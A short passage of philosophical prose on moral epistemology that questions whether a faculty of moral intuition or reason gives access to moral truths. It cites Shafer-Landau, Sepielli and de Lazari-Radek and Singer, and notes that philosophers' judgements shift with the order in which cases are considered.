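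But nobody has shown that there is such a faculty, and Shafer-Landau admits that philosophers would first have to explain much better how our faculties work and how to tell them apart. Sepielli similarly worries that de Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute our knowledge of impartial moral truths to a general faculty of reason without saying enough about how it gives us access to them. Philosophers' moral judgements are also affected by the order in which they consider cases, which gives some reason for doubt, since we wouldn't expect the order in which someone considered red and green to affect whether she thought a thing could be both all over.
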